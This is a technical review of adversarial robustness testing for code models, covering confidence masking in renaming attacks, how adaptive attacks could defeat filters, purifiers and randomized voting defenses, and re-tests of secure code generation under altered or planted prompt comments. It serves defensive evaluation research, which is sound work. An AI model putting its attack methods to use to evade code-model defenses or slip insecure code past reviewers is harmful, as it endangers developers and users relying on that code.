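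Most black-box attacks on code resemble TextFooler more than they resemble the attack Soll and colleagues used. Duan and colleagues say that ALERT, BeamAttack, ITGen and CODA work in the same setting as their own Strike, where the attacker sees a classifier's confidence scores. RNNS also relies on confidence scores, and each round builds on the best names from earlier rounds, so one arbitrary choice could misdirect the next round.

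ALERT relies on confidence in both its greedy and its genetic stage, and misleading confidence in the first would also hurt the second. But ALERT checks the predicted label of every program it tries and stops at the first wrong one, so it will recognize any adversarial example it happens to test. Masking can only make it harder to find the ones that need several renamings. ALERT renamed several variables per program on average when it attacked the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, so many of its successes probably depended on using confidence to choose a series of renamings.

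Gradient-guided attacks vary more in how a model's confidence affects them. Yefet and colleagues add a multiple of the gradient to a one-hot vector, in which the current name's entry is 1 and all others are 0. If the gradient is tiny, the current name keeps the largest entry unless the attack excludes it from the comparison. Their targeted attack should be less affected than their untargeted one, because the loss for a wrong label is large when the model is sure of the right one. Its gradient therefore doesn't vanish, provided the software computes the loss directly from the logits. The k-adversary ranks names by gradient, and that ranking may survive, but it then compares the losses of finished programs, which could all round to zero. The smoothing that Srikant and colleagues used wouldn't help, because an average of zeros is still zero.

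Some attacks avoid the problem. For code summarization, Strike compares the generated sentence with a reference summary and doesn't use the model's probabilities. The attack on code search uses cosine similarity, which doesn't pass through a softmax. Replaying saved adversarial examples needs only the predicted label, so masking can't inflate the measured robustness, although such tests overstate it for other reasons.

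No one appears to have published a direct test of this effect on a code model, for example by running ALERT on a detector before and after rescaling its logits. The claim that confidence can mislead code attacks is therefore an inference from how the attacks work and from the results on text. The inference is strong for a deliberately rescaled model, since ALERT and TextFooler use confidence in nearly the same way. It is still unknown whether any published defense for code models is robust because of masking.

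Some evidence suggests that ordinary code models aren't badly affected. Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned seven models, including CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to detect vulnerabilities and predict defects. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On vulnerability detection, CodeBERT's accuracy was 63.3% and the calibration error of its ordinary confidence score was 14.6 points, so its average confidence was at most 78%. The same calculation gives at most 94% on defect prediction. Both limits are far below the rescaled text classifier's 99.98%. But none of the seven models was adversarially trained, and Raina and colleagues found the problem in models that were.

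The vulnerability detector fine-tuned on ALERT's examples clearly wasn't masked, since RNNS fooled it more easily than before the fine-tuning. Other defended models need checking if confidence-guided attacks did worse on them. For instance, RNNS succeeded less often on models trained with its own examples, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness. They may well be right, but reporting the models' confidence, or rerunning the attack using their margins, would help confirm it.

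Gradient masking can occur even in a model with no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to tell filled bubbles on ballots from empty ones. The task is so easy that one network, ResNet-20, became completely certain, and the gradient at the first step of the attack was exactly zero for all 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The network kept 100% accuracy even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, a sure sign that the attack wasn't working. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked the difference between the logits instead, accuracy at that setting fell to 0%. A code classifier with an easy task, such as recognizing one program generator's style, could have the same problem.

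### Recovering the signal

The simplest remedy is to rank names by the margin instead of the confidence. In the two-label example, the margin falls from 60 to 40, so the attack can detect that the first renaming helped. With more labels, the margin is the right label's logit minus the highest of the others. But using logits isn't always enough. Carlini and Wagner found that one older attack failed on distilled networks even when it used them, because it gave as much weight to labels with no chance of being predicted as to the runner-up.

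An attacker who receives full-precision probabilities for every label may not need the logits, because the logarithm of the ratio between the right and wrong labels' probabilities is the margin. At margins of 60 and 40, the right label's probability rounds to 1, but the wrong label's is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, respectively. The attacker can't recover the margin this way if a service rounds its probabilities to a few decimal places or returns only the top one.

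Recalibration is useful when the evaluator wants to run an existing attack without changing its code. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least the simple version. However, when they replaced temperature calibration with a more flexible method, Platt scaling, on the underconfident text classifier, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21% to 70%, so the change made the masking much worse. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that temperature scaling increased CodeBERT's calibration error on vulnerability detection from 14.6 to 20.3 points, but they divided the confidence scores, rather than the logits, by the temperature, so their result may not apply here. In any case, the attacker's goal is to find successful attacks, not to reduce calibration error, so an evaluator can run the attack at several temperatures and count a program as robust only if it survives all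 of them. This doesn't give the attacker any new edits, because the temperature affects only the search.

An attacker who can't access the logits can search on a substitute model, also called a surrogate. In the experiments of Raina and colleagues, this revealed only a small part of DDi-AT's vulnerability. Under TextFooler, DDi-AT had 52.47% accuracy on examples made on the ordinary model, compared with 56.54% under a direct attack and 18.36% after calibration. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), examples made on a surrogate also exploit quirks of its weights, which the target may not share. The paper proposes using the surrogate to guide an attack on the target instead of copying the examples. When a defense only rescales a model's outputs, the original model is a perfect surrogate because its predictions are identical.

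The last resort is to ignore confidence and use only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues recommend such attacks because a defense can defeat confidence-based attacks by thresholding its outputs. Label-only attacks usually take many more queries, though, and defenses that add randomness can confuse even these. Random search is the simplest option. If the space is small enough, such as a single edit per program, the attacker can try everything. For a function with five variables and 10,000 possible names for each, two renamings already give about a billion versions, which is too many to check for most models. But if the attacker must choose from 50 natural names per variable, there are only about 25,000 versions with one or two renamings, and checking them all would give the exact robust accuracy for that threat model, regardless of the confidence scores.

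## Defenses added when the model is run

Some defenses are meant to make a trained model more robust without changing its weights. A developer can put a filter in front of the model to remove or repair suspicious names, or can run the model on many altered copies of a program and take a vote. Both suit large models that cost too much to retrain and commercial models whose weights are secret. An evaluator can easily test them the wrong way, by attacking the main model alone and adding the defense afterwards. Rescaling a model's logits also leaves its weights unchanged, but it doesn't make the model more robust.

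### Removing names that don't fit

Yefet and colleagues built a filter for code2vec based on the idea that an adversarial name usually has little to do with the code around it. The name `ttypes`, which replaced `array` in their sorting function, is an example. Since code2vec represents each name as a vector, the filter can measure how badly a variable z fits its context:

distance(z) = ‖ average vector of all the other names and literals − vector of z ‖

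The filter finds the variable with the greatest distance. If that distance exceeds a threshold σ, the filter replaces the name with a placeholder for unknown names. Otherwise it leaves the program unchanged. A low threshold stops almost every attack but also hides useful names. Yefet and colleagues chose σ = 2.7 after trying different values on validation data.

The table compares the filter with other defenses. The last two columns give the percentage of correct predictions that stayed correct under an untargeted attack. The undefended model has an F1 of 100 because the test set contains only methods that it named correctly.

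| Defense | F1, no attack | Renamed variable | Added unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00 | 22.83 |
| Outlier filter | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.73 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 99.33 |
| All variable names hidden | 79.98 | 100 | 100 |
| All variable names hidden, model retrained | 90.40 | 100 | 100 |

The filter protects against renaming better than adversarial training does, needs no retraining and lowers F1 by only about 2 points, but its protection varied with the attacker's target prediction. It raised the survival rate from 10.39% to 99.98% when the target was `mergeFrom`, but only from 55.65% to 60.27% when it was `load`. Many of the harmful names for `load` must therefore already have fitted their context well enough to pass the filter.

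Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the main model but not the filter. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has both, which makes a large difference here because the filter is so easy to account for. An attacker who knows about it can compute the distance for every name in the vocabulary, discard those above 2.7, and pick the most harmful of the rest. Yefet and colleagues report no such search. With a width and depth of 2, their attack tried at most six names for each variable, which leaves almost the whole vocabulary untested. The 74.35% is therefore an upper bound against an attacker who knows about the filter, and the true figure is probably much lower.

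The filter also removes at most one name per program. An attacker allowed two edits could rename one variable and add an unused variable with an even stranger name. The filter would then remove the unused variable's name and leave the renamed variable in place. This attack exceeds Yefet and colleagues' one-edit limit, but few real attackers would limit themselves to one edit.

### Repairing names with a language model

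A language model can judge a name by what the variable does in the program, which distance between vectors captures only roughly. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4 rate the naturalness of adversarial examples from 1 to 5, using examples from four renaming attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. The average rating was 1.16 for MHM, 1.18 for WIR (which replaces important names at random), 1.94 for ALERT and 2.33 for BeamAttack. At least 70% of ALERT's examples scored 1 or 2 for every combination of model and task.

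This seems to conflict with the ratings Yang and colleagues collected, in which programmers gave ALERT's names close to 4 out of 5. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it included the original program beside the altered one and told GPT-4 which was adversarial, while a reviewer of new code has no original for comparison. Mu and colleagues also had six programmers rate examples. Their scores matched GPT-4's exactly for 86% of MHM's examples but only 49% of ALERT's, though 90% of the scores for ALERT's examples were within one point.

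Mu and colleagues then created EP-Shield by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GPT-4's ratings and repairs. EP-Shield first scores a program's naturalness. If the score is low, it looks for names that an attacker may have replaced and changes them to names that fit their purpose. It is not allowed to change anything else. In one example, an attacker had renamed a Java method from `float4` to `f256` and a parameter from `d` to `j`, and the victim model summarized the method as "Calculate the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the method `calculateFloat` and its parameters `byte1` to `byte4`, and the victim model then summarized it as "Calculate a float from four bytes".

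The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples on which each defense restored CodeBERT's correct output. The first three rows are averages over the four attacks used to train EP-Shield. The other rows involve an attack or a task that was not used in its training.

| Test | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.32 | 98.81 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22 | 95.93 |
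| Code summarization | 74.74 | 91.08 |
| Vulnerability detection, RNNS | 73.02 | 99.50 |
| Authorship, MHM | 58.43 | 70.76 |
| Authorship, ALERT | 65.38 | 76.92 |
| Authorship, RNNS | 60.92 | 68.97 |

Mu and colleagues generated the main test examples by attacking undefended models, then trained EP-Shield on half of them and tested it on the other half. They report no attack that queried the purified model. The results show that EP-Shield can repair names chosen without taking it into account. This evidence is limited in the same way as the evidence from replayed examples for fine-tuned models. Even without an attack on the purified model, EP-Shield failed on 23% to 31% of the authorship examples.

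Mu and colleagues suggest that attacks could use the naturalness score as a constraint, which would be a good start on an adaptive attack. The attacker would reject any name that lowers the score to 2 or less. Of ALERT's successful examples against CodeBERT, 8% on clone detection and 24% on code summarization already scored 3 or more, although ALERT did not use the score. The defender could raise the cutoff, but this would flag more unaltered programs. Flagging scores of 2 or less flags 4% to 9% of them, depending on the task. A cutoff of 3 flags 7% to 17%, and a cutoff of 4 flags more than 60%.

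An attacker could also ignore the score, send every candidate through the whole system, and keep the names that do the most harm after the repair. Mu and colleagues estimate what this would cost if GPT-4 did the purifying. ALERT makes over 2,000 queries per program on clone detection, and at about 300 tokens each, that comes to $18 for one adversarial example. They cite this figure as a reason to use a small model instead. But a cheaper purifier also makes the adaptive attack cheaper, and most attackers could easily afford 2,000 runs of a model this size.

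### Voting over altered copies

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, a defense that misspells most of a program's identifiers instead of trying to find the altered ones. It makes 100 copies of each program and, in each copy, inserts, replaces or deletes characters in a random 90% of the identifiers. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way, so the program still works. The model classifies all the copies, and the defense returns the most common label.

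The method relies on adversarial names being fragile. An attacker chooses a name for its exact effect on the model, and misspelling the name often removes that effect. The model's prediction for the original program doesn't depend on exact spelling in this way, so copies with misspelled names mostly keep the right label.

Han and colleagues compared ENBECOME with two defenses that retrain the model. RoPGen trains on programs with automatically altered coding styles. SPACE, from Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, is adversarial training that never produces an altered program. It shifts the vectors that represent identifiers in the direction that raises the loss, with the same shift for every occurrence of a name. These are the attack success rates on CodeBERT, in percent:

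| Task and attack | Undefended | RoPGen | SPACE | ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, MHM | 36.12 | 20.50 | 23.40 | 8.80 |
| Vulnerability detection, ALERT | 46.80 | 21.47 | 29.85 | 8.74 |
| Vulnerability detection, CODA | 44.39 | 23.34 | 28.64 | 11.70 |
| Clone detection, MHM | 8.71 | 2.19 | 5.76 | 0.95 |
| Clone detection, ALERT | 17.73 | 3.92 | 10.64 | 1.36 |
| Clone detection, CODA | 38.10 | 10.51 | 21.03 | 1.68 |

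ENBECOME has the lowest rate in every row, even against CODA, which changes a program's structure. (For clone detection, the paper gives RoPGen's average as 3.52%, but the three rates average 5.54%.) Clean accuracy rose slightly on vulnerability detection, from 61.86% to 62.15%, and stayed at 96.72% on clone detection. The main drawback is that predictions are slow, taking 0.7 seconds on vulnerability detection and 1.5 seconds on clone detection, roughly 50 to 110 times as long as with the retrained models.

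Han and colleagues never say that the attacks queried the voted output. They define the success rate as the share of a set of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, which fits a replay of examples made on the undefended model. In one experiment, they tested ENBECOME against ALERT on 1,000 programs, with 10,000 copies per program. ALERT averaged roughly 1,900 queries per program in the tests by Du and colleagues. With that many queries, a live attack at the reported speed would have taken one machine years, so Han and colleagues probably replayed saved examples, at least in that experiment.

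SPACE also did better in this comparison than in tests by Li and colleagues, who introduced it. In their tests, it reduced ALERT's success against a GraphCodeBERT vulnerability detector from 76.95% to 65.89%, or by about a seventh. In the table above, it reduces ALERT's success by more than a third. Han and colleagues may have used an easier test, but the difference in models could also explain the gap.

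### How randomness hinders a search

If an attacker did query ENBECOME directly, the random misspellings would interfere with the search for adversarial examples. Suppose a renaming lowers a model's average confidence from 0.90 to 0.88, but random changes to the input make each reading vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who compares one reading before the renaming with one after it will see a drop only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The adversarial examples still exist, but the noise often leads the attacker to choose the wrong names while searching for them.

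The attacker can overcome the noise by repeating each query and averaging the results. Averaging n results divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 50 results on each side the attacker detects the drop about 98% of the time. This takes 50 times as many queries, so a search that needed 2,000 would now need 100,000. Athalye and colleagues broke randomized image defenses in much the same way.

In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a random defense's apparent strength comes from noise. They trained a text classifier to work with a few randomly chosen words masked. When run, it can classify one masked copy of a text or average its predictions over several. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

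| Hidden words | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65 | 97.95 | 99.68 | 100 |
| 2 | 76.57 | 90.84 | 93.11 | 96.27 |
| 3 | 70.05 | 86.34 | 90.08 | 92.76 |
| 4 | 65.34 | 78.86 | 79.74 | 82.64 |
| 5 | 68.35 | 86.31 | 90.70 | 96.26 |

The attack succeeded more often in every row when the classifier averaged over more copies, even though averaging should make a classifier steadier. Moon and colleagues conclude that the robustness came largely from obscuring the attack. In this experiment the defender's averaging gave the attacker a clean signal, but an attacker facing the one-copy version could get a similar signal by sending each text 50 times and averaging the results. The final text would still have to fool a single random copy, but a text that fools the average will usually fool many of the copies too.

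Majority voting can further obstruct an attack by hiding the model's confidence and leaving the attacker with only a label. For this reason, Moon and colleagues averaged their defense's logits instead in their main tests. When they switched to voting, the accuracy of a BERT movie review classifier under the TextFooler attack rose from 56.40% to 77.20%. Much of that increase may again come from a misleading search signal.

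ENBECOME combines random changes with a majority vote, so it could benefit from both. An adaptive attacker wouldn't need to see the votes, because the method and the original CodeBERT are both public. With a copy of the fine-tuned model or a good substitute, the attacker could make 100 misspelled copies of each candidate program, average the model's margin over them, and keep the names that lower the average most. This search would favor names that still mislead the model when misspelled, perhaps long ones with several harmful parts. With about 1,900 candidates at 0.7 seconds each, it would take some 23 minutes per program, or less than two days for a sample of 100. Han and colleagues report no such attack.

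### What the certified radius rules out

ENBECOME also comes with a certificate, which Han and colleagues call the first for code models. Its logic is easiest to follow for a slightly different defense that hides most names completely and keeps k of the program's h identifiers, chosen at random for each copy. Suppose an attacker has renamed r identifiers. If a copy keeps none of those r, it is identical to a copy of the original program, and the model must give the same answer. Only the other copies can differ, and their share is

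β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from h. If the model gets a share p of the original program's copies right, it gets at least p − β of the attacked program's copies right. As long as p − β is above one half, the vote can't change.

Nobody can test every possible copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If the model is right on all 100 sampled copies, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. For a program with eight identifiers, where each copy keeps one, the guarantee is as follows.

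| Identifiers renamed | Copies that may change (β) | Copies still certain to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Even a unanimous vote supports a guarantee for only three of the eight names. For clone detection, Han and colleagues report an average certified radius of 2.39 identifiers out of 8.20. For a program with a radius of 2, the guarantee is meant to rule out every attack that renames up to two identifiers, whatever the new names are and however long the attacker searches. It doesn't apply to attacks that rename more identifiers, insert dead code or rewrite loops, so it doesn't cover CODA's structural edits. Because 2.39 is an average, some programs have a smaller radius and may have no protection.

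The paper is also inconsistent about whether its guarantee includes changes to exactly r identifiers, where r is the radius. The theorem includes them, but the description of the algorithm covers only changes to fewer than r. On the stricter reading, the average guarantee for clone detection is closer to 1.4 renamings than 2.4. For vulnerability detection, the average radius is 1.63 out of 6.55. Many realistic attacks would exceed that radius, since ALERT renamed an average of 3.5 variables in successful attacks on an undefended CodeBERT detector.

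A more serious problem is that the proof treats the selected names as hidden, while ENBECOME only misspells them. If an attacker renames `array` to `ttypes`, a copy of the attacked program might contain `ttypxes` where a copy of the original contains `arrqay`. Because the two copies differ, the model may treat them differently, and the key step of the proof fails. The proof also multiplies β by p before subtracting it from p, which assumes that whether the model is right doesn't depend on which names a copy keeps. This matters little when p is near 1. But with p at 0.7 and β at 0.25, the paper's formula gives 0.525, which is enough for a guarantee, while the safe formula, p − β, gives 0.45, which isn't. The reported radii are therefore not yet a valid certificate for the system that Han and colleagues tested, although hiding the names and using the safe formula would fix both problems.

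### Between a certificate and an attack

A valid certificate gives the lower bound on robust accuracy that no attack can provide. For a fixed threat model, such as renaming at most two identifiers,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

where certified accuracy is the share of programs that the model gets right with a guarantee covering two renamings. Imagine 100 programs, of which the model classifies 96 correctly. The certificate covers 60 of them, and the best attack so far fools the model on 15, leaving 81 correct. True robust accuracy is then between 60% and 81%. A better attack might lower the upper figure, and a better proof might raise the lower one.

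No attack can push the upper figure below 60%, however much computing power it uses, because the certificate covers every program within the limit, including those nobody has tried. This is its main advantage over a test result, which the next attack may overturn. Because this guarantee rests on sampling, it can still be wrong for an occasional program, here with a probability of up to 0.1%. If attacks break certified programs more often than that, either the edits exceed the threat model or there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

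An attack restricted to the certified radius is therefore a good check on a certificate, and ENBECOME needs one because of the gap in its proof. The published figures can't serve as that check, because the attacks used to measure success rates had no matching limit on renamings, and we can't tell from an average radius how many programs have a guarantee against one, two or three renamings.

The two bounds can also be equal. When Yefet and colleagues hid every variable name from code2vec, all renamings of a program became the same input, so the model's score under any renaming attack equals its score without one. Hiding the names lowered F1 for predicting method names by nearly 10 points, even after retraining, but it might lower performance much less for vulnerability detection. At its strongest setting, ENBECOME made about as many random edits to each selected name as the name had characters,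 and the detector's accuracy fell only from 64.1% to 62.9%. A detector that relies so little on names might do almost as well with every identifier replaced by a placeholder. That would take one run instead of 100 and rule out every renaming attack, but Han and colleagues don't report trying it.

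## Secure code generation methods re-tested under changed prompts

Most of the defended models covered so far read a finished program and label, name or rank it. Other code models write programs, which developers want to be secure. An attacker can target these models by changing the prompt, which is often an unfinished function with comments describing what it should do. Testing them is harder than testing a classifier, whose answer can be compared with a label. A request for code that looks up a user in a database has many correct solutions, some secure and some not, so each generated program has to be judged individually. If the judging is too lenient, a defense can look strong even when nobody attacks it.

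Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-tested three well-known methods with changed prompts and a stricter judge. Methods that had scored around 90% on security now produced secure, working code less than 5% of the time, mostly because the judge was stricter.

### Prefixes, instruction tuning and prompt repair

SVEN, which He and Vechev (2023) presented in *Large Language Models for Code*, leaves the model's weights alone. It learns two prefixes, one for secure code and one for insecure code. A prefix is a short sequence of vectors that the model processes as if it came before the prompt, and it adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters. He and Vechev trained the prefixes on 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. In the edited parts of a secure function, one of the losses for each token is

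−log { P(token | secure prefix) / [P(token | secure prefix) + P(token | insecure prefix)] }

which pushes the two prefixes apart. In the unedited parts, another loss keeps the predictions close to the original model's, to preserve its general coding ability.

SafeCoder (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*) changes the model's weights by mixing security examples into instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each example has a request, a secure answer and an insecure answer. In one example, the answers differ only in the length of an encryption key, which is 2048 bits in the secure answer and 1024 in the insecure one. Training raises the probability of the tokens that make an answer secure and adds a penalty of −log(1 − P(token)) for those that make it insecure.

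*PromSec* (Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a black box and repairs the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, and a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it, counts the program's weaknesses. If it finds any, a separate neural network edits a graph of the program to remove them. GPT-3.5 then writes a prompt that could have produced the repaired program, and that prompt starts the next round. The loop ends when the analyzer finds no weaknesses or after a set number of rounds (20 in the main tests).

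### The original tests

He and Vechev tested SVEN on 18 unfinished programs, each prone to one kind of vulnerability. They discarded completions that didn't compile or parse and checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer. SVEN raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3% for CodeGen-2.7B, a small open model. SafeCoder's tests added 42 similar tasks and also used CodeQL. SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's rate from 66.6% to 91.2%. Nazzal and colleagues don't give a single rate for PromSec, but report that it removed most of the weaknesses that the analyzer Bandit counted in 100 Python programs.

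All three papers tested whether the code still worked separately from whether it was secure. The SVEN and SafeCoder papers used HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems with unit tests, so a model could do well on both tests by writing safe but useless code on the security tasks and working code on HumanEval. For PromSec, Nazzal and colleagues mainly compared program graphs. They also ran random inputs through 20 programs, all of which behaved as before.

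PromSec and SafeCoder are also each evaluated with an analyzer that was part of their own design. PromSec uses Bandit to decide when to stop and then to score the result, while SafeCoder uses CodeQL to check its new training examples and then its output. This resembles testing a defense with the attack used to train it, because anything the analyzer misses counts as secure both times. On vulnerability types missing from its training data, SafeCoder barely helped CodeLlama-7B, which scored 49.3% without it and 50.4% with it.

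He and Vechev tested SVEN on changed prompts adapted from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot. That study used 16 variations of one task prone to SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Some variations had misspellings, and one placed an insecure function before the task. SVEN's code was 100% secure on all of them, but SQL injection was the best-covered weakness in its training data, accounting for a quarter of the programs.

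### Changed prompts with the original judges

Tessa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in the prompts. One version replaced the original comment with a novice's informal question. Another reversed security advice, changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". They also tried removing all but one comment. PromSec's input was a complete vulnerable program, so they could also add dead code, reassuring comments or hints about insecure practices.

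They began with each method's original tests and judge. The table shows the percentage of outputs that the analyzer called secure.

| Prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.7 | 89.0 | 88 |
| Security advice reversed | about 81 | 80.6 | 95 |
| Student's question | about 85 | 86.3 | 90 |

Reversing the advice did moderate damage to SVEN and SafeCoder. The other changes lowered SafeCoder's score by only two or three points, and some of that may be chance, since Tessa and colleagues ran each test once with a fixed random seed. They call SafeCoder "highly susceptible" to such shifts, but their later paper, *Position* (2026), describes its fall from 89.0% to 86.3% as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness", which fits the numbers better.

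When the prompt contained reversed advice, the security rate of code generated with SVEN's insecure prefix rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. It should have fallen if the model were following that advice. Unfamiliar prompts seem to weaken both of SVEN's prefixes, which moves the model back toward its undefended behavior.

PromSec's score rose under all nine changes, reaching 98% with 200 lines of dead code. This contradicts the claim in the paper's conclusion that dead code significantly degrades security. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. They also suspect that scoring with Bandit is unreliable, because each extra round gives PromSec another chance to pass Bandit's checks, whether or not the program improves.

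### A judge that runs the code

To compare the methods on equal terms, Tessa and colleagues used CodeSecEval, a benchmark from *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024). Its Python tasks come with unit tests that check both behavior and security. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o also judged every program. For SVEN and SafeCoder, there were 67 prompts with ten attempts each, and a missing output counted as a failure. These are the results with unchanged prompts, as percentages of the expected outputs:

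| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a program | 79.4 | 73.4 | 100 |
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Passed the unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Did not run properly | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

CodeQL, the standard used in the original test, approved 88% of the programs SafeCoder produced on the new tasks, almost the same share as before. The fall to 3.0% comes from judging the programs by a different standard, with the prompts still unchanged.

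Tessa and colleagues estimate that CodeQL overstates security by a factor of 7.4 for PromSec, 11.4 for SVEN and 21.6 for SafeCoder, dividing CodeQL's approval rate by the share of programs that passed the unit tests. These factors reflect both the vulnerabilities CodeQL overlooks and its approval of code that doesn't work, which it was never designed to detect. CodeQL overlooks more than 20% of real vulnerabilities, according to Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. One of PromSec's programs crashed because it called a method that its input didn't have, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classified it as secure. Dai and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the defense CodeGuard+ left only the import statements and an empty function.

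Harmless functions that return the wrong number also raise the factor of 21.6, so it doesn't mean that CodeQL misses 95% of vulnerabilities.

Tessa and colleagues intended to count a program as secure only if all four judges approved it. The rates they report under this rule, 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, can't be right because they exceed the pass rates for the unit tests alone. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the reported rates nearly match GPT-4o's verdicts, which suggests a mix-up. The abstract's range of 3% to 17% under changed prompts has the same problem. The unit-test results are a safer guide, and the true rates of approval by all four judges can only be equal or lower.

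Unit tests can also be too strict. One task is to write a function that loads a login token with cPickle, a Python tool for restoring saved objects. The test supplies a token in JSON instead and requires a signature check that the prompt doesn't mention. A program that followed the prompt exactly would fail. If many tasks are like this, the unit tests understate how often the methods succeed.

The low rates also don't show that the defenses broke the code, because Tessa and colleagues didn't run the common test on any undefended models. The underlying models were already weak. CodeGen-2.7B solved only 14.0% of HumanEval problems on the first try without SVEN, and 11.7% with it.

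Dai and colleagues tested the same three methods and CodeGuard+ on two benchmarks with more than 1,000 tasks each, judging every program on both security and function. Many of the methods did worse than the undefended model when the two were measured together, sometimes because they deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task.

How much the secure rate falls when code must also work depends on the benchmark. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced an earlier test of both security and correctness, with 91 prompts. According to *Position*, SVEN's code was secure 71.91% of the time on that test, and both secure and correct 29.14% of the time. The rate fell by a factor of about 2.5, far less than on CodeSecEval.

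### What the changed prompts added

Tessa and colleagues then repeated the common test with two of the changed prompts. The last three columns show the percentage of expected outputs that passed the unit tests.

| Method | Original claim | Unchanged prompts | Security advice reversed | Student's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 92.3% secure | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | 91.2% secure | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
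| PromSec | Most weaknesses removed | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Reversing the advice cut the rates for SVEN and PromSec by more than three quarters. SafeCoder's rate fell from 3.0% to 2.8%, a difference of about one program out of 670. SVEN's count fell from about 39 programs to 9, so a handful of tasks could account for much of the drop.

The changed prompts seem to have produced more broken or missing code, with little sign of more vulnerable code. The share of programs that ran but failed a test, which includes the vulnerable ones, fell or barely changed for all three methods. For SVEN, it fell from 27.6% to 23.3% with reversed advice and to 21.3% with the student's question. SafeCoder produced nothing for more than half of the expected outputs with the student's question, and 76.0% of PromSec's programs didn't run properly.

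A developer needs code that is secure and works, and the common test shows that these methods rarely provide it. An attacker usually needs code that works but is insecure, since a program that crashes at once is unlikely to reach users. Tessa and colleagues don't separately report what share of the code works but is insecure. The clearest evidence that changed prompts lead to more vulnerabilities is still the loss of 8 to 13 points in the original tests, which used CodeQL to assess security.

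### A broader test, but still a static one

GPT-4o wrote the changed prompts from fixed templates that did not use the defended models' answers. This is a static attack by the definition used for the other defenses, although it covers more kinds of prompt than the original tests. The paper's threat model lets the attacker query the defended model, but the attacks don't use those queries to search for better prompts.

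An adaptive attacker could have GPT-4o write fifty versions of each comment, run them through SVEN, and keep any that led to a working program with a security hole. An evaluator could also skip the new search and take the worst result for each task across the prompts already tried. Either test could reveal more vulnerabilities than Tessa and colleagues found.

In another respect, their test is harsher than the attacks on classifiers. Renaming a variable doesn't change a classifier's right answer, but some of these prompts change what the model is asked to do. The template for the student's question has GPT-4o ask, openly or indirectly, for behavior that would lead to the vulnerability. A developer who writes the comment "skip certificate verification" for a test on their own machine may want that, and a model that complies hasn't clearly failed. If a stranger planted the same comment in a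 shared repository, the same output would be a successful attack. The prompts alone don't show which case applies, so a security claim for a code-writing model should specify whose comments the model is supposed to trust.

### A later defense with a separate judge

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) separates the tests that guide repair from those that produce the final score, which PromSec did not do. Its method, SecGent, looks up descriptions of weaknesses relevant to a task and has a language model write one functional and one security test before it writes any code. SecGent accepts a repair only if it improves the result on one test without worsening the other. The final score comes from the tests in *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark of 119 tasks, and the repair loop never sees their results.

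On CWEval, 92.1% of the programs SecGent generated with Claude Sonnet 5.5 were both secure and functional. That figure isn't comparable with the 3% to 13% on CodeSecEval, since the tasks and models differ. Much of the improvement probably comes from the stronger model, because the best competing method scored only about 5% lower with the same model. CWEval's tasks were also used as written, so the result doesn't measure how a planted comment with instructions to skip a security check would affect SecGent.
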